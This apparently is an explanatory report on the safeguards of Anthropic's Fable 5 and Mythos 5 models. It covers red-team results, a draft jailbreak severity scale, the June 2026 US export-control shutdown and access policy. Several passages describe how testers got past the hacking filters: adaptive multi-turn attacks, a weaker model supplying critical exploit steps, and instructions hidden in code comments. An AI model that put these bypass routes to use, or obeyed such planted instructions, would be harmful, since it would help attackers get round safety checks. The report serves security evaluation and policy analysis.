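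Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Until then, Fable 5 was working at full capability, so Opus 4.8 could in principle take over a half-finished exploit. Fable 5 doesn't seem to achieve much in those early turns, though. In hacking tests that Anthropic ran for its launch announcement, a block stopped the work instead of passing it to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress.

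UK AISI's tests of whole attacks give a better idea of what the filters hold back. In findings it gave to Anthropic, the institute judged early versions of Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 took over The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's best result. It did not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial network, which Mythos Preview had sometimes completed.

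UK AISI had also built a third network, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model had taken it over by June. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. Nobody was defending these networks either, and UK AISI drew the same limited conclusion as it had for Mythos Preview.

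The filters now have more to hold back. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs.

All of these capability tests use requests that are openly for hacking work. They show what Fable 5 gives a customer who doesn't hide the purpose of a request, but a serious attacker would hide it.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic recognises a third, minor grade of jailbreak besides narrow and universal ones. Suppose a thief wants to attack the online shop with the invoice flaw and has found a way to prompt Fable 5 that gets something past the filters.

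- **Minor:** Fable 5 lists flaws in the shop's code that other public models could also find. The filters block many such requests only as a precaution, so the thief has got into the safety margin and gained little.
- **Narrow harmful:** Fable 5 writes a working exploit for the shop. The same trick fails when the thief asks for ransomware or picks another kind of target.
- **Universal:** The same trick unlocks exploits, ransomware and most other hacking work, against any target.

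A narrow jailbreak can do damage, but an attack usually takes many steps, and the attacker may need a new jailbreak for each one. A universal jailbreak removes that work, and the attacker could also sell it to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, regardless of the other three factors.

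A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any change to the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The score makes sense as a measure of danger, but a falling score doesn't mean the filters have improved.

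### Attacks on the safeguards before the launch

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", who test a system by attacking it. The company gave many of its testers hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failed attempt was probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model.

The table shows the main tests Anthropic described at launch. Several testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.

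| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | No universal jailbreak, several narrow ones |
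| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed no task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Between two and three days | Partial success, no complete long task |

The launch announcement's best-known figure, more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, came from a bug bounty that the security company Gray Swan ran with Anthropic. The contest paid people for finding weaknesses. Participants could write their own instructions for the model and use other tools, but the target model had to do the key intellectual work.

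Nearly all of those hours went into the public contest on Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but its own probe. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are not identical. The hours are also Anthropic's own estimate, and 1,000 hours for 100,000 attempts averages 36 seconds each. That suggests many quick tries and probably much less of the patient work that a universal jailbreak might require.

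The private contest did target Fable 5, and nobody succeeded. It was so difficult that Anthropic had to switch to paying participants by the hour because they might have lost interest. But the contest was short, and its identity checks limited how many people took part. Participants in both contests also had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks.

Anthropic's own automated attacker made up for some of these limits. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it could go back and retry after a block. It got Opus 4.7 with its normal safeguards to complete 73% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and only 5% for Fable 5.

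Most of those tasks were simple. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server, which is a step in a ransomware attack but also ordinary office work. Anthropic argued that the remaining 5% therefore did not indicate a serious weakness. This is reasonable, because harmless-looking tasks are the hardest for a classifier to recognise. But the attacker was a weaker model than Fable 5, and a skilled person working with a stronger model might do better.

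Anthropic also wrote at launch that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. That claim was limited to the production system. Trajectory Labs had gotten a working exploit for a Firefox flaw from Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, and needed five days to adapt its approach to the launch version. The approach did not work on other tasks, which makes it a narrow harmful jailbreak, but it shows that these safeguards could fail on a realistic task.

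### Why two testers got opposite results

The unnamed partner and UK AISI attacked the final launch version of the safeguards. The partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether or not the partner used one of the 30 public techniques. Within a few hours, UK AISI's experts got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws.

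The results probably differ because the partner used known methods and UK AISI developed a new one. Anthropic can train its classifiers on any technique that is already public. The partner's result is good evidence that a casual user who copies a jailbreak from the internet will fail, but weak evidence that an expert will.

After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task in a row. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and it was still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. UK AISI warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks and had little time to do so.

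On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor, including the one that had led to the government's order. UK AISI's result doesn't seem to fit that grade. A jailbreak that allows several steps of malicious work sounds closer to a narrow harmful one, and UK AISI was trying to broaden it. Anthropic may have meant only the jailbreaks reported since the launch.

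### Why finding none doesn't mean that none exists

If each of the 2,000 submissions to the private contest had a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a jailbreak, there would still be about a 37% chance that all of them would fail. An attacker who made 20,000 attempts with the same odds would almost certainly succeed.

Unlike lottery tickets, real attempts can improve as attackers learn from their failures, and some attackers are far more skilled than others. A failed search by ordinary participants is therefore even weaker evidence of what the best attackers could do. The safeguards also have to stop every attempt, because an attacker who finds one universal jailbreak can reuse it until Anthropic notices.

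The record of earlier models also gives reason for doubt. Computer Weekly reported that UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, although its experts were taking longer to find universal jailbreaks. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

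Fable 5's safeguards did better than that record. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying UK AISI's automated technique to them and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions. The tests support Anthropic's claim that a universal jailbreak would be slow and costly to find, but they don't show how slow or costly, because most testers stopped after a few days.

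### Tests after the launch

A researcher claimed publicly in June to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that persuading the model to drop its own refusals doesn't disable the classifiers, which run separately. This last point follows from the design, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the examples contained.

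*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes a much larger automated test, which used four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three AI judges voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Most successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure, while disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The researchers concluded that the overall averages understated the remaining weakness.

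The pattern fits the contrast between the unnamed partner, which used ready-made techniques, and UK AISI, which developed its own. But the study covered many kinds of harm besides hacking, so its overall results don't directly measure Fable 5's hacking filters.

The most useful independent comparison came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

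The $14,000 is a minimum, since FAR.AI did not break Fable 5 with any budget it tried. That sum would deter most amateurs, but a criminal group expecting to extort millions could easily afford it. FAR.AI published the results four weeks after Fable 5's return, so it probably tested the model with the extra classifier Anthropic added in late June. The safeguards at launch may have been somewhat weaker.

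In September, Anthropic published further tests alongside Fable 5.1. It had revised its automated attacker's tasks, retested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found them about equally robust. The revised tasks included stealing data, exploiting real flaws and building programs that copy themselves, and an automatic check determined whether each attack had reached its goal.

Anthropic also hired outside testers again. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could have turned into a weapon.

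Gray Swan wrote its own tasks and used an automated attacker on them. The attacker got useful answers to 2 of 200 questions, neither from the 100 that Gray Swan classed as clearly harmful. Gray Swan also ran tests using 24 pieces of code with known flaws. Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes wrote an input to demonstrate them, which its rules allow, but it produced no working exploit.

Better classifiers may not prevent the kind of help Fable 5.1 gave in the four sessions at Trajectory Labs, because Anthropic's rules allowed each contribution and the target was never revealed to the model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have reached similar results unaided. If so, the testers gained little from Fable 5.1, but Anthropic did not report a test of this expectation.

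Anthropic's summary of the evidence also became more cautious. In June, it said nobody had discovered a *universal* jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to develop and kept secret could get a lower rating. Anthropic has not reported finding one, but its September statement doesn't rule it out.

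UK AISI's attack was the most promising one at launch, but the public still doesn't know whether it eventually worked on long tasks or whether Anthropic's later changes stopped it. The list of safeguards research on UK AISI's website runs to 23 November and includes no final report on Fable 5. The institute may have given its results to Anthropic privately so that the company could fix any weakness first.

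## Why did the US government have both models switched off after three days?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials said the bypass gave users a dangerous hacking ability and that Anthropic had refused to deal with it. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated.

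### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Officials also distrusted some of the organisations Anthropic had added to Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

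The government did not object to the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice of the 9 June release several times, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, according to the people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

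The main events of Friday 12 June, in US Eastern Time, were these:

- **1 p.m.:** The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a company source.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed the export controls.
- **9:59 p.m.:** Fable 5 stopped answering Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, who had a script sending it a greeting about once a minute.

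The two sides disagree about what happened before 1 p.m. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company source said the 1 p.m. call was the first warning of a national security threat and that the caller gave no details.

### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff.

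Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

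Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests reached Fable 5 through other companies' software. An American firm's sales tool might pass along questions from an employee in Ohio and a Canadian colleague at the next desk, and Anthropic would see only the firm's account. Guessing users' nationalities would have been risky, because Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

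Mythos 5 had far fewer customers, all organisations that Anthropic had approved, but they employed foreigners too. The order may have covered this model because of earlier worries about who had access to Mythos. The reported bypass doesn't explain it, since Mythos 5 has no hacking filters to get past.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

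The second ground is odd because the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Applying export law to ordinary use of an AI model was also new. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

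Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument. A Fable 5 customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay calls this weak grounds for treating access as an export, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

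Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, he argued that some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattacks. This theory fits the order poorly, because Lutnick placed the controls on the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

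The department's case was strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and much weaker for the public. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known.

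Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so writing the demonstration evidently did not require an especially capable model.

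Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders routinely want, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings.

More than 100 security leaders also asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, headed the group. According to SC Media, their open letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. On 30 June, however, Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5 was better at both than any other model.

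The comparison tests show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but they do not show what the same bypass would have produced on harder code. Because Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, an official who saw the filters fail on easy flaws could reasonably worry that they would also fail on difficult ones.

### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's public account the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. The table compares this account and remarks by unnamed officials with Anthropic's account.

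| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the bypass | It made a "cyber weapon" usable | It gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to act, so export controls were a last resort | The company had 90 minutes and no details |
| Effect on other companies | Only models at the level of Mythos or above pose this threat | The same standard would stop nearly all new releases |

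A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic built a fix within three weeks, but it could hardly have built and tested one in 90 minutes, so the only way to meet the deadline was to withdraw the models.

Officials may also have had unpublished evidence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

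The government's explanation later changed. In July, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about reports of Jassy's warning. According to S&P Global (2026), he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the rules for this kind of letter did not require them to.

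Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so any study of this bypass must have been very quick. Kessler may have meant a broader evaluation of Mythos-class models that had begun earlier. That would fit the report that the NSA already wanted controls, but it would also mean the bypass mattered less to the decision than Sacks suggested.

An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, while Herrera and Nolan describe Jassy raising the matter himself. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money from the shutdown, so a plot to harm a competitor is an unlikely explanation.

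Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had argued since April that this hacking ability was too dangerous for general release, so it was in a weak position to complain when officials took a possible leak of it seriously.

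Other critics objected mainly to the precedent. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government could now switch off an American model whenever somebody reported one. Anthropic predicted that the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", which was an exaggeration if officials meant to apply it only to Mythos-level models. But Anthropic expected several rivals to reach that level within a year, and nobody knows how to build a model that resists every narrow jailbreak.

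Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, found it absurd to bar Britons from the best American models while favouring the export of advanced chips to China. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can switch it off.

Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Two days before the order, he had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. His proposal included protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic therefore objected mostly to the process and evidence behind the order, not to the government having such a power.

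### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. The eventual settlement did not require such safeguards.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, which removed the need to check each user's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under the controls. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

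Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Financial Times, as cited by Engadget, reported that he did so because Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon's researchers had used. It does so in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new technique.

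The new classifier also produced more false positives in everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic says that the work in Amazon's report was routine and defensive, and that the filters were meant to block it only as part of their safety margin. If so, customers faced more interruptions so that Anthropic could block something harmless. Less than three months after the order, Fable 5.1 allowed such searches of source code.

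Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the department, because Kessler later said it assesses such risks at CAISI. CAISI's reported opinion doesn't quite contradict the order, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. But only Anthropic's summary of that opinion is public, and it doesn't specify whether CAISI had reached it before the order.

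### Promises to the government

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with strong hacking abilities. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to qualify.

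The executive order also states that its section on new models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says the June shutdown therefore looked like a way around the government's own policy. The shutdown and the order can be legally compatible, because the order left the Commerce Department's existing powers untouched. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would not have expected to need a licence on 12 June.

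As part of the settlement, Anthropic made four sets of promises:

- **Early access:** For models that make a major advance in areas relevant to national security, government testers will get both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- **Warnings:** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the fixes. It will also join the clearinghouse set up under the executive order to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.
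- **Research:** Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **Common standards:** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

The promise to share safeguards goes further than the executive order, which mentions access only to models. This matters for a split release because testing the bare model would show what Mythos 5 can do, but not how well the filters stop Fable 5's customers from using those capabilities. Early testing might not have prevented the June dispute, though, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

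These commitments are voluntary, but developers that refuse them could now face restrictions. Kessler told Congress that developers know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process in the executive order. According to Mayer Brown, another developer, evidently OpenAI, said on 26 June that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

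### A severity score for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It had been developing its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to provide one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that the scale was based on CVSS, the system security teams already use to score software flaws.

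Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria to get a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they may not lower it.

The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding. The scores are the author's own illustration, not Anthropic's or the government's.

| Criterion | Question | Score | Reason |
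|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0 | Weaker public models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Above 0 | It worked on more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How easily can somebody who knows the technique turn it into an attack? | Unclear | The public accounts don't say how much work the researchers had to do |
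| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Disputable | Amazon reported it privately, which favours a low score, but Moussouris's account suggests that others could find it easily |

The result is level 0, and only the first row, capability gain, matters because the scoring stops when a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. The two sides disagreed about that row. If the bypass had enabled Mythos-level hacking, as officials feared, capability gain could have scored as high as 4 and the other rows would have counted too. The scale would therefore not have settled the argument in June, but both sides could have used it to decide what to test, such as trying the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

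The draft is also mainly a guide for developers. Anthropic says it will immediately start work on countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks, but the scale doesn't set a level at which a government should withdraw a model. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own products also has a reason to choose a generous comparison for the first criterion.

In late November, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft, so the partners had apparently not agreed on a final version. Anthropic had begun using the terms by September.

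A related scheme for reporting jailbreaks started sooner, when Fable 5 returned. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had opened it for researchers to submit ways past the model's safeguards against hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the scheme as much more open than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and may warn other developers about the same jailbreak. But it doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

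## Who got Mythos 5, who was left out, and how has access widened?

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, about 200 organisations whose software very large numbers of people depend on. Small security firms and independent researchers mostly did not get access. Since August, some business customers have been able to get the model's findings without prompting it. Since October, individuals who pass an identity check have been able to apply for a Mythos model with some of its hacking filters loosened.

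### The first circle

Project Glasswing began in April with 11 launch partners. Besides the cloud, software and banking companies already named, they included the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Members could scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests. Fable 5 later blocked much of this work for everyone else.

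On 2 June, Anthropic invited roughly 150 organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. They included Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing to 150 Organizations in 15 Countries*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

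Anthropic chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked. This standard favours suppliers over their customers. A single hospital would be unlikely to qualify, but a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might, and each hospital would benefit once it installed the company's patches.

The US government has taken a growing part in choosing Glasswing members. In April, Anthropic described only "ongoing discussions" with officials about the model. It worked with the government before the June expansion, though officials distrusted some of the organisations it added. During the June export controls, the Commerce Department decided for several days which organisations could use Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic was still working with government partners to add Glasswing members. Since October, officials have helped it review new applicants for the least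 restricted level of access.

Foreign members may have had to wait longer for newer models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it said only that a small set of vetted organisations could use it. A community summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says these were all American until October. If that second-hand account is right, Samsung and SK Telecom went without Mythos 5.1 for about a month.

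### Should AI companies choose the defenders?

Organisations spent the two months after April lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security companies have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on which models they can use, and the AI companies decide who gets the best ones. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while a startup with a rival product had to persuade Anthropic to give it access. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access, because it sells its own security product.

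The restriction hurt firms that sell penetration tests more than firms that only look for flaws. By September, the public Opus 5 had roughly caught up with Mythos at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them.

Small firms also had trouble with Anthropic's older scheme for professionals, the original Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security applications complained that filters had made Opus 4.8 almost unusable in Cursor. Anthropic's application form sent the developer back to Cursor, which replied that it would offer verification to Enterprise teams first. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program* lists an essay by security researcher Andre Boyle, who called the programme broken and urged the security community to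 speak up about it.

The security company ArmorCode was among those given access. Its chief product officer, Mark Lambert, told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", and that verified access let his teams reason about attacks in as much depth as an adversary would.

Volunteer maintainers could apply for access to Mythos Preview from the start through a programme called Claude for Open Source, but Anthropic could turn them down. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Independent researchers who did not maintain a project had no comparable route to access.

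Defenders outside the United States also risked being cut off by the US government. The June order cut them all off at once, including those Anthropic had already approved.

The main argument for limiting access to a small group is that each added organisation is another possible source of leaks. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the risk rises with the number of organisations whatever the true figure. A stolen account is less dangerous than stolen weights, because Anthropic can close the account once it notices the theft but could not take back a copy of the model.

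Justin Beals, who runs the cybersecurity startup Strike Graph, accepted this argument, telling SiliconANGLE that a controlled release was "the right instinct". But he warned that organisations with access become valuable targets. He wanted continuous checks on their security and more openness about the results, because "opacity is not a security strategy". His objection applies however many organisations have access. Limiting access to a few well-known companies gives thieves fewer targets but makes those targets easier to identify.

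### Getting the findings without prompting the model

On 21 August, Anthropic introduced a way to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic reasoned that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Users who receive only a specific kind of result, such as a suggested patch, have far less opportunity to steer it.

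The online shop whose invoices any customer can read could use Claude Security in this way, provided it had an Enterprise plan:

1. An administrator at the shop turns on Claude Security.
2. A programmer selects the repository, the collection of files that holds the shop's code.
3. Mythos 5 scans the code and returns a list of flaws. Each entry has a category from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The invoice flaw might appear as a missing permission check.
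4. The programmer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the repair. There she works with whichever models her company already has, so the scan doesn't give her Mythos 5 for anything else.
5. A person reviews and approves the patch before it goes into the shop's code.

The programmer can never ask Mythos 5 to turn the invoice flaw into an attack. A thief with her password couldn't either, and couldn't keep rewording a request until it got past the filters. This prevents the kind of repeated, adaptive prompting that worked best against Fable 5's safeguards in tests.

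The list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic describes the product as a scanner for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could copy open-source code into a repository and scan it, or scan private code stolen from a company. The attacker would then need another tool or a skilled person to write the exploit. Someone who broke into a customer's account could also read about every flaw the customer had not yet fixed.

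Outsiders can still try to influence the model without a chat box. Mythos 5 has to read the code, and an attacker could hide instructions in it, for example in a comment meant for other programmers. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to check that the model keeps to its task, but it gave no test results for them in the August announcement.

Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. This could help small organisations more than Claude Security does, because they wouldn't need an Enterprise plan with Anthropic. But a fixed product can't replace direct access for professionals such as penetration testers, because it prevents them from asking the unexpected questions and follow-ups their work requires.

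### Credits for open-source software

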